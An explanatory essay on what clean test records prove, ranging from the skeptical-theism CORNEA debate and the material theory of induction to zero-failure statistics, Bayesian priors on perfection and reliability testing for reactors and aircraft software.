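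They tested this reading with a modified lottery. Holt buys the only ticket in a church raffle, which is sure to win, and one of a million tickets in another raffle. His brother Klep steals one of the two, and Holt can't tell which. Klep, who always confesses truthfully, then admits to taking the church ticket. Holt is now almost certain that his remaining ticket will lose, and he is surely right to be.

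By McBrayer's reasoning, in the nearest world where Holt's remaining ticket wins, that ticket is the million-to-one ticket. Klep makes the same confession in that world, so the confession is not evidence. But before the confession, Holt could have held a winner in two ways, and holding the church ticket was by far the more likely. Given only that Holt holds a winner, the probability that Klep took the church ticket is about one in a million, so the confession easily passes Wykstra and Perrine's test.

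The same reasoning works for Patrick. Suppose his father at first thinks it equally likely that Patrick naps on 95% of afternoons and that he never naps. If Patrick is awake this afternoon, the chance that he is a regular napper is only about 5%. A long record of naps would therefore be surprising if Patrick were awake today, so it is evidence that he is asleep.

Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, derives the threshold of 0.5 from Bayes' theorem, but the theorem gives a much stricter limit. For a claim's probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.99, its odds have to rise from 1:1 to 99:1, so the evidence can have a probability of at most about 0.01 if the claim is false.

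A fixed probability limit is not enough to identify good evidence either. Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs imagine that the doctor looks at the needle and then rolls a three on a die. Even if the needle is filthy, the probability of seeing no germs and rolling a three is about one in six, well below 0.5. Perrine answers that CORNEA gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, and that the combined evidence is just as probable if the needle is clean. The second answer is better because it compares the two probabilities, as a likelihood ratio does. A long test report full of irrelevant detail is also improbable, whether or not any failures remain.

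Merlussi and Miranda find a gap in the defence. If the statement about probability implied the statement about nearest worlds, McBrayer's examples would count against both. Perrine had argued that it doesn't, using an example in which someone draws the crimson ball from an urn that also holds one scarlet, one cream and one blue ball. Given that the ball is not crimson, the probability that it is red is only a third. Yet it seems false that if the crimson ball had not been drawn, the ball drawn would not have been red, since it might have been the scarlet one. The example works on David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened, which allows several worlds to be equally near. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, which allows only one nearest world, the statement about what would have been drawn is neither true nor false, so the example doesn't settle whether the implication holds.

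This probably doesn't save McBrayer's objection. To use it against Holt, he has to say that Klep would have made the same confession if Holt had held a winner. But the arithmetic shows that this confession was extremely improbable given a winner. If McBrayer is right about the nearest world, Holt's case shows that a confession can be extremely improbable given a winner even when it would have been the same if Holt had held one.

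### What has to link the cases

The sceptical argument mixes the two readings. On the nearest-worlds reading, its first premise rules out good evidence such as Klep's confession. The first premise is reasonable on the probability reading, but the second premise then means that a clean record is just as probable if some untested case is a failure as if none is. Whether that is true depends on how the cases are connected.

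Two hypothetical hospitals each think there is a 5% chance that their program will get tomorrow's first dose wrong. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that its program uses a faulty formula, which would get 10% of doses wrong, at random. The second hospital's program looks up each dose in a table, and the hospital knows that the typist who filled in the table had a 5% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others. Both hospitals test 50 other doses and find no failures.

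At the first hospital, tomorrow's dose can be wrong only if the formula is faulty, and a faulty formula would pass 50 tests about 0.5% of the time. Passing them therefore lowers the chance of a wrong dose tomorrow from 5% to about 0.05%. At the second hospital, the same clean record leaves the chance at 5%, because errors in different entries are independent.

So the sceptic is partly right, because tests that find no failures are evidence about an untested case only if some fact links that case to the tested ones.

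Melchior's examples show that the sensitivity of an inductive belief depends on whether the observed cases would have been different if the unobserved one had been. In one example, Carl sees many black ravens and infers that the next will be black. In the nearest possible worlds where it isn't, it is a rare albino and the other ravens are still black. Carl would hold the same belief, so it is insensitive. In the other example, Rachel hears that all the classmates she asks got a B in an exam, and infers that she did too. Unknown to her, a lazy examiner threw a die to choose one grade for everybody. If Rachel hadn't got a B, her classmates wouldn't have either, and she wouldn't have believed that she did, so her belief is sensitive.

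Melchior concludes that sensitivity is a poor condition on knowledge, since Carl and Rachel seem to be in equally good positions and only one of them meets it. That is a fair objection to a theory of knowledge, but the difference between the two cases is useful for testing. One throw of the die settled every grade, just as one formula settles every dose at the first hospital, whereas a mutation affects a single raven, as a slip affects a single entry in the table. The philosopher Kelly Becker says that in cases like Carl's we can know only that the next case will probably fit the pattern. Similarly, someone who has tested part of a mistyped table can say that errors seem rare, but not that the next entry in particular is correct.

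A tested case can also differ from an untested one because time has passed between them. Melchior describes Sarah, who has seen her friend Tim in a red T-shirt all day and last saw him half an hour ago. If he is still on a hiking trail with no other shirt, what she saw still indicates what he is wearing now. If he has gone into town, he may have changed his shirt. Similarly, a test still indicates how a program will behave if no one can alter the program between the test and its use, but a program that installs updates overnight may have changed since it was tested.

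### Random sampling

Random sampling allows tested cases to provide evidence about untested ones even when the cases have no common cause. Suppose the second hospital's table has 10,000 entries and the hospital no longer trusts the 5% figure. The pharmacist uses a random number generator to pick 300 entries, checks them and finds no errors. If 2% of the table were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss every error only about 0.2% of the time. The hospital therefore has strong evidence that less than 2% of the table is wrong, without assuming that an error in one entry makes an error in another more likely.

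The pharmacist's sample is evidence about the unchecked entries because the generator picks entries without regard to whether they are right, so a wrong entry is as likely to be in the sample as any other. If the pharmacist had checked the first 300 entries in the table instead, the result might be weak evidence about the last 300, which the typist entered late on a Friday.

As with Cook's marbles, the sample supports a claim about the proportion of bad cases but is almost no evidence about whether a single bad case exists. The sceptic is therefore nearly right that the tests don't support the claim that no errors remain, but wrong to say the same of the claim that errors are rare.

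### One crystal for all

Scientists often generalise from a few specimens not chosen at random. In her 1903 doctoral dissertation, Marie Curie reported that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. She had separated it from several tons of uranium ore residue and had at first prepared only a few tenths of a gram. Yet she wrote about radium chloride in general, and ten years later Ernest Rutherford repeated the claim for radium salts without qualification.

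Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, asks what entitled Curie to infer the crystal system of all radium chloride from her samples. Norton's answer is a fact that mineralogists had established over the previous century. The crystals of a substance vary in shape, but the shapes generally all belong to the same one of six systems, each with its own symmetries. Once Curie knew the system of one sample, she could infer the system of the rest. The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" can't justify the inference, because Curie's samples were also in Paris, and nobody would conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris.

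The word "generally" is needed because some substances crystallise in more than one system. Curie took the risk that radium chloride was one of them.

Norton holds that every good induction depends on facts about its subject, and that no rule of induction works everywhere. For example, people can infer from a run of snowy winters that future winters will be snowy if the climate is stable, but not if it is warming. In an earlier paper, Norton compares bismuth with wax. Chemistry books give the melting point of bismuth from a few samples because bismuth is an element. "Wax" names many different mixtures, so a few samples show very little about the melting point of wax in general.

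Wayne's method tests one input from each class, and a proof that the program treats the whole class alike justifies extending the result to the untested inputs. Without such a proof, a pharmacist who tests one patient per weight band is only assuming that the result holds for the rest of the band.

One worry about Norton's theory is that the linking facts themselves rest on induction. Mineralogists had examined only some of the world's crystals, so they needed a further fact to draw conclusions about the rest. Norton argues that the classic problem of justifying induction doesn't arise for his theory in the way it does for theories built on universal rules. Testers face a more practical difficulty because they have to decide based on what they know, whereas Norton counts an induction as good if the linking fact holds, whether or not anyone knows that it does. If a hospital wrongly believes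 that its program treats all adults alike, its inference will seem to it as sound as Curie's.

### From one population to another

Suppose a hospital tests its program only on adults, but on so many that it is sure the program never fails for them. It then lends the program to a second hospital, where 30% of the patients are children. The failure rate there could be anything from zero to 30%, and testing another million adults would not lower that maximum. In general, if a share s of the new cases are of kinds that never came up in the tests, the highest failure rate consistent with the tests is at least s.

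The tests do set a useful limit on the failure rate at the second hospital when both hospitals see the same kinds of patient in different proportions. If the program fails equally often for a given kind of patient in both places, and no kind is more than r times as common at the second hospital as at the first, then the second hospital's failure rate is at most r times the first's. It reaches that limit when all the failures affect kinds of patient that are r times as common there. For example, if r is 10, a program that fails on fewer than one patient in 200 at the first hospital will fail on fewer than one in 20 at the second. If the second hospital sees a kind of patient that the first never sees, no value of r is large enough, and the tests set no limit.

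The hospital can't get any limit for children from tests on adults without adding an assumption, such as that the program uses the same formula for both. The assumption may be well founded, but it can't come from the adult tests. Kaur found the same problem with using fixed sets of hostile prompts to judge AI models in ordinary use.

Rowe's argument has this weakness too. He treats the goods we know of as a sample of all goods. The philosopher Michael Bergmann objects that we have no reason to think the sample is representative. If he is right, examining more of the familiar goods won't help, because the unfamiliar ones may be different.

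### Where every tested case is small

Mathematicians can check enormous numbers of cases without error, but they have particular trouble drawing conclusions from them about unchecked cases. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10^18. In *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), the philosopher Alan Baker argues that these results give no good reason to believe the conjecture. Every number checked so far is tiny compared with almost all whole numbers, and a number's properties often depend on its size. The sample is therefore biased, and further checking won't correct the bias, because the numbers people can reach will always be small in this sense.

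Random sampling can't remove the bias, because no method of drawing from all whole numbers can give each the same positive probability. However small that probability was, the probabilities would add up to more than one. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, examines an imaginary lottery machine that picks among all the whole numbers without favouring any. Ordinary probability does not apply to it, and even the share of even numbers among many draws need not settle near one half.

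A conjecture George Pólya made in 1919 shows that Baker's worry is realistic. It says that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved the conjecture false without finding a specific failure. The smallest limit at which it fails is 906,150,257, which Minoru Tanaka identified in 1980. Anyone checking each limit upwards from 2 would have found no failure in more than 900 million cases.

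Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 concerns a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to n. A number adds 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, subtracts 1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and adds nothing if any prime divides it more than once. (The number 1 adds 1.) Mertens checked every number up to 10,000 and conjectured that, for every n above 1, the total is smaller in size than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without identifying a number at which it fails. Computers have since calculated the total up to 10^16, and the conjecture holds throughout that range. After the first few dozen numbers, the total stays below 0.6 times √n in size.

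A plausible explanation is that the total outgrows √n very slowly. Steven Gonek conjectured that its largest swings, divided by √n, grow like a power of log log log n. This triple logarithm is about 1.3 when n is 10^16 and doesn't reach 2 until n has about 700 digits, so the first 10^16 cases would show little of the growth.

Baker's conclusion is still too strong, because the first failure of a false conjecture may be small enough to find. Pierre de Fermat thought that all numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 were prime, but the number for n = 5 is not. The detection probability of a check up to 10^18 is the probability that a false conjecture has a failure below 10^18. This probability is hard to estimate, but it is rarely zero.

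It also matters whether the bias is toward cases that are more or less likely to fail. There are 6 ways to write 100 as the sum of two primes, 28 ways for 1,000 and 127 for 10,000. If the number of ways keeps growing roughly like this, Goldbach's conjecture is most likely to fail for small numbers, which are the ones computers have checked. Baker himself attributes mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture largely to this growth. This is a reason to record how narrowly each case passed, as well as whether it passed.

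Tests can sometimes form part of a proof about every case, if a separate argument covers the cases that were not tested. The weak Goldbach conjecture, for example, says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved it for all odd numbers above about 10^27, and he and David Platt used a computer to verify it for the smaller ones.

### Three conjectures settled in 2026

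The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known and harmless set, lie on a single line. The function's behaviour controls how the prime numbers are spread out. By 2021 Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked about 12 trillion zeros and found every one on the line. In 1962 the number theorist J. E. Littlewood had written that he believed the hypothesis was false and that there was no evidence for it. He had reason to distrust small cases, because in 1914 he had proved that a standard formula for estimating the number of primes must sometimes give too low a figure, although it had given too high a figure in every range anyone had checked.

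In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct. The 12 trillion zeros had agreed with the hypothesis, but the proof doesn't show that they were strong evidence for it. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that Mertens's running total eventually stays below any power of n greater than the square root. Mertens's own conjecture set a tighter limit and would have implied the hypothesis. The 10^16 calculated totals fit both equally well, even though Mertens's conjecture is false.

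Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Mathematicians had proved this for all maps of degree two, and for two-dimensional maps up to degree 100.

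By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The proofs of particular cases were sound, but those cases weren't representative of the rest. A three-dimensional counterexample can be extended to four dimensions by adding a coordinate that stays unchanged, but it doesn't yield a two-dimensional one, so it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. If so, even a very long brute-force search that found nothing would have been weak evidence for the conjecture.

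In 1946, Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than n pairs. His unit distance conjecture was that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, the largest possible number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The Decoder (May 2026) reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

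Checking small cases could never have revealed this failure, because the conjecture restricts only what eventually happens as n grows. It is compatible with any results for the first million values of n. Mathematicians had, however, searched for 80 years without finding an arrangement that beat the grid by enough. How strongly this supported the conjecture depended on how likely they were to think of such an arrangement if one existed.

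## What a run without failures shows about the failure rate

If testers draw cases independently from real use, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate directly from the number of trials without a failure. But however many such trials they run, they cannot conclude that the rate is zero without a further assumption.

### The rule of three

If a program fails on a fraction p of the cases that arise in use, n independent random trials will all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

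(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean trials, this gives 0.99%. A simpler estimate of the bound is 3/n, which gives 1% for 300 trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np is about 3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended this shortcut to doctors in 1983, and statisticians call it the rule of three. The pharmacist's 1,000 matching doses put the program's failure rate below about 0.3%, which supports the hospital's claim that fewer than one prescription in 200 will have a wrong dose.

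Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a particular complication can say only that its risk is probably below 10%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a program's true failure rate is 1%, about 5% of testers who run 300 trials will see no failures and report an upper bound slightly below 1%, which is too low. The 95% is not the probability that this program's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on the prior.

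### A single best estimate

In a 2013 Canadian broadcast, one speaker called the safety of a series of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had reported an incident there. An opponent replied that the risk could be very small but never zero. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, used this dispute to ask what probability an analyst should assign to such an incident. The obvious estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero, but a disaster with zero probability drops out of a risk analysis.

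Statisticians have proposed several replacements.

| Estimate after n clean trials | Formula | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of failures | 0/n | 0 |
| Quigley and Revie's estimate | 1/(2.5n) | 1 in 2,500 |
| Estimate used in explosives testing | 1 − 0.5^(1/n) | about 1 in 1,440 |
| Bayesian average, all rates equally likely beforehand | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 1,002 |
| Rule of three (an upper bound) | 3/n | 1 in 333 |

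Quigley and Revie (2011) chose their formula to limit the worst error an analyst could make. They warn that the rule of three is far too pessimistic as a best estimate, since it is meant as an upper limit. They also object to switching to a special formula only when the count is zero.

Some analysts instead assume that the first failure is about to happen and estimate the rate as 1/(n + 1). Breitung and Maes point out that this gives a pipeline with no incidents almost the same risk as one with a single incident, estimated at 1/n. The owner may then spend money on the wrong pipeline.

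### Bayesian estimates

In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) gave software testers Bayesian formulas for estimating a program's failure rate when tests have found no failures. The formulas combine the results of random tests with prior assumptions about the failure rate and information about which inputs arise in use.

In a Bayesian estimate, the tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and each clean trial shifts it towards the lower ones. Engineers often use a beta distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, because it makes the arithmetic easy. The expected failure rate starts at *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after *n* clean trials it is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The starting distribution has the same effect on this estimate as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b*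 trials.

Setting a and b to 1 treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. The expected rate then falls from 1/2 to 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 trials without a failure. If a supplier's earlier programs averaged one wrong dose in 1,000, a hospital might instead choose a = 1 and b = 999, and the same tests would lower its estimate to 1 in 2,000.

The formulas of Miller and colleagues also let testers adjust the estimate when the mix of inputs changes. A simple way to do this is to estimate the failure rate for each kind of patient and weight the estimates by how common each kind is. Suppose 900 of the pharmacist's prescriptions were for adults and 100 were for children. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the estimates are 1 in 902 for adults and 1 in 102 for children. For a hospital where half the patients are children, the combined estimate is about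 1 in 180.

But the same calculation gives about 1 in 500 for the original hospital, twice the estimate the pharmacist would get from the same tests without separating adults from children. The estimate is higher because the uniform prior starts with an expected failure rate of 50% in each group, so splitting the patients into two groups applies that high starting rate twice.

A uniform prior is therefore not a neutral way to represent ignorance. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, say that ignorance has no unique representation. Someone who knows nothing about the failure rate could instead think it as likely to lie between 1% and 10% as between 10% and 100%. Bertolino and Strigini consider this closer to how people usually reason about software.

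*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting everything one knows into the prior, and warns that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 300 patients, while an older operation kills one patient in 200. A surgeon who takes the rule-of-three figure as the new operation's death rate will put it at 1%, twice the old rate, and may stay with the old operation even though the record slightly favours the new one.

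### A test for a nuclear reactor

The main protection system of one nuclear reactor ran on software. It had to shut the reactor down safely when the sensors showed a dangerous condition, and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 such demands. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, report that the utility company volunteered to demonstrate this rate by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure.

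Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 demands without a failure. That is the smallest n for which 0.999^n, the probability of a clean record at a rate of 1 in 1,000, is at most 1%. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior needs almost the same number, 4,602, to be 99% sure.

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 10% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a rate of about 1 in 90,000. Many systems that meet the target are therefore likely to fail at least once during the test.

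After a failure, engineers repair the fault and test again. The regulator might ask for another 4,603 demands without a failure, ignoring everything that happened before the repair. Littlewood and Wright object that a system that never improves will eventually pass such a test if engineers repeat it often enough. If the system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it will pass about one time in 100.

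They propose that the length of the second test should depend on when the first failure occurred. With a uniform prior, the numbers are:

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

An early failure suggests a poor system, so the second test is longer than the first. If the system fails late, the earlier demands it handled without failing are still some evidence that it is reliable. The calculation assumes that the repair does not introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount.

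### One failure in a billion hours

Critical computers in airliners are commonly required to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

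The rule of three works for hours as well as trials if failures occur at a constant rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

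Butler and Finelli then examined several ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to repair each fault that testing reveals, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after programmers had removed one fault and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear (by coincidence, the same figure as before). Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini report data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

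Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about once in 3 billion hours. But the versions may share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. There is a 92% chance that this never happens in 100 years of testing. The testers might then conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate for the system that is about 300 times too low.

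Testing faster than real time works for systems that seldom receive an input. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing shrink to 16 days. A flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it this way saves no time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. But as the tests get longer, doubts about the test equipment and about whatever judges the answers come to matter more than the number of trials.

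Even failure-free service may not be enough to show that a system meets the required failure rate. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each. It also says that Airbus flight-control systems have apparently never had a critical failure. If that is true of the A320's roughly 150 million hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in 50 million hours. That limit is still 20 times the required rate, and nobody could have had this evidence before the aircraft carried passengers.

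### Trials that resemble one another

These calculations all assume independent trials. Littlewood and Wright think this is reasonable for a reactor, where demands are far apart in time. The assumption is less reasonable for the pharmacist if the 1,000 prescriptions belong to 100 patients with ten each. If the program gets one dose wrong for a patient with failing kidneys, it may well get that patient's other doses wrong too.

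Survey statisticians correct for this by replacing n with an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and r is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group. Kaur applied the same correction to families of hostile prompts. If m is 10 and r is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 prescriptions count as about 526 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.57%. If r is 1, the program gets either all of a patient's doses right or all of them wrong, so the pharmacist has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%.

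The formula is easy to explain when failures are rare. If one of a patient's ten prescriptions has a wrong dose, each of the other nine has a probability of about r of having one too. When r is 0.1, each wrong dose comes with an average of 0.9 others. Wrong doses therefore occur in clumps of about 1.9 and affect only about half as many patients as they would if they were spread out. This makes a sample of patients more likely to miss them all. If the clumps vary in size, the formula is conservative, because it somewhat understates the chance of finding one.

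The pharmacist can't estimate r from a clean record, because r depends on how failures clump and a clean record has none. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the failures of an earlier version of the program.

### How a low rate becomes "none"

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a clean record implies about the future if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m trials will all be clean is

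(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The probability of n + m clean trials, (1 − p)^(n + m), averages 1/(n + m + 1) over all values of p from 0 to 1. The same average for n clean trials is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first average by the second gives Laplace's formula.

After 1,000 matching doses, the hospital can be 99.9% sure that the next dose will be right. It has a 50% chance of getting through another 1,000 without a wrong one, and a 0.5% chance of getting through the 200,000 it writes in a year. The probability falls towards zero as m, the number of further doses, grows. Littlewood and Strigini obtained the equivalent result for continuous running, using a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. They found that a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

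By this reasoning, no test record can support the claim that the program has no failures. Laplace's prior spreads probability evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, so it gives no probability to a rate of exactly 0. As Bertolino and Strigini note, a claim that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the tests show.

Anyone who hopes to end up believing that there are no failures must therefore give that claim some probability at the start. Suppose the hospital gives it one half and spreads the other half evenly over all the other rates. A program with failures would then produce n clean trials with an average probability of 1/(n + 1), so the posterior probability of no failures is

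1 / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the program is perfect is 99.9%. But suppose the hospital thinks that if the program isn't perfect, its failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 prescriptions. Such a program would pass 1,000 trials 99% of the time, so the same clean record raises the probability of perfection only from 50% to about 50.25%.

After 1,000 clean trials, the uniform prior leaves almost no plausible alternative to a failure rate of zero, even though it seems cautious because its average failure rate is high. It puts 99% of its probability on rates above 1%, which the clean trials almost rule out. It puts only 0.001% on rates below 1 in 100,000, at which 1,000 trials would usually produce no failures.

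Bertolino and Strigini used a prior that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of failure rates, down to the smallest rate the tester considers possible. The table compares priors of this kind with the others. All of them start with a 50% probability of perfection.

| Where the other 50% lies | Perfection after 1,000 clean trials | Perfection after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
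| Evenly over tenfold ranges, down to 10^−6 | 69% | 98% |
| Evenly over tenfold ranges, down to 10^−14 | 57% | 64% |
| All on a rate of 1 in 100,000 | 50.25% | 99.995% |
| All on a rate of 1 in a trillion | 50% | 50% |

The smallest nonzero failure rate a tester considers possible can matter more than the tester's initial probability that there are no failures. After a million clean trials, a tester who initially gave perfection a 10% chance but ruled out nonzero rates below 10^−6 should be about 87% sure of it. A tester who gave it a 50% chance but allowed rates down to 10^−14 should be only 64% sure. The conclusion depends on the prior over small rates because n clean trials provide almost no information about rates much smaller than 1/n.

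### The probability of perfection

Some reliability engineers have tried to use such priors directly. Zhao and colleagues call a program perfect if it will never fail in its operating environment. They concede that nobody can be certain a program is perfect, but they think a sufficiently simple one may be, so an assessor can reasonably assign a probability to perfection.

One reason to estimate the probability that a system is perfect is that users often care about its whole life. To be 99% confident that a reactor's protection system will survive 100 demands, an assessor needs a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 demands. For 1,000 demands, the rate has to be ten times lower. A 99% probability of perfection gives at least 99% confidence for any number of demands.

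Perfection is also useful in systems with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. If channels A and B each fail once in 10,000 demands, engineers can't multiply the two rates, because a demand difficult enough to make A fail may also make B fail. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes a way around this that Littlewood and John Rushby developed. Suppose B is so simple that there is only a 1% chance it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. The multiplication is legitimate because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The calculation assumes that the assessor knows both numbers. If the assessor is 99% sure of the limit for A and 98% sure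 of the limit for B, the doubts add up, leaving 97% confidence in the product.

In their 2015 paper, Zhao and colleagues asked how much clean trials can raise the probability of perfection when an assessor states only two beliefs. For example, the assessor might assign a 50% probability to perfection and a 1% probability to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. The remaining 49% lies between zero and 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, all of it lies just above zero, where no feasible amount of testing can distinguish it from perfection. Clean trials can then rule out only the 1%, so the probability of perfection can never exceed 0.5/0.99, or about 50.5%. It practically reaches this limit after about 10,000 clean trials.

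The engineers found this disappointing, and argued that reasonable assessors would not hold such an extreme prior. They suggested ruling out priors that concentrate probability on a single non-zero rate and then, within the beta family, those that concentrate it towards both ends of the scale. Under the most pessimistic prior that remained, with the same two starting beliefs, the probability of perfection rises to 56% after 1,000 demands without a failure, 78% after 10,000 and 96% after 100,000. Assessors have to rule out priors before seeing the test results, or they could pick whichever prior gave the answer they wanted.

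These figures depend on the assumption that an imperfect program is unlikely to have a very low failure rate. Under that last prior, it has only about a 0.4% chance of failing less than once in a million demands. The faults that appeared only once in 5,000 years are a reason to doubt this assumption. A large program may contain many such faults and fail fairly often, but a small program with only one of them would look perfect in any feasible test. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their numbers are realistic.

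A programmer can also make small failure rates less likely by writing the program so that any fault causes frequent failures. A run without failures is then stronger evidence that the program has no faults. But Bertolino and Strigini point out that if a fault gets through, users will run into it more often. They recommend helping testers notice more errors instead, for example by checking the program's intermediate results during tests, because this doesn't make failures more frequent in use.

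### Evidence other than tests

If trials alone can't establish perfection, the case for it has to come largely from how people designed and built the program. Safety standards for software mostly prescribe ways to avoid faults, find them, or prove that there are none. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that following these practices is evidence that a program may be perfect, but not that its failure rate is below a particular figure. Anyone who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours seems to concede that the program is too complex to be perfect, and it is then hard to see how they could justify such a low rate. Zhao and colleagues think a claim of perfection can be more believable if the design is simple enough that its designers had a real chance of getting it right. Bertolino and Strigini likewise accept a substantial prior probability of perfection for simple software built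 to very strict standards, but not for most other software.

Engineers can estimate the probability that a program is perfect by treating it as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. The probability is then the share of those programs that are perfect, weighted by how likely the process is to produce each one. Earlier programs from the same process serve as trials of it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to a process that had succeeded every time. After ten successes in a row, the rule gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next program will also succeed. They considered even this optimistic, because a new program is never quite like the old ones and engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two programs are.

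It is also hard to tell whether earlier programs were perfect. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2018 that an assessor knows only that they have run for a long time without failing, which could also mean that their failure rates are very low. Assessors therefore face the problem of small rates again when they try to learn from earlier products. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, calculated how much the clean records of earlier products should raise confidence in a new one's reliability, and found that even excellent records raised it only modestly.

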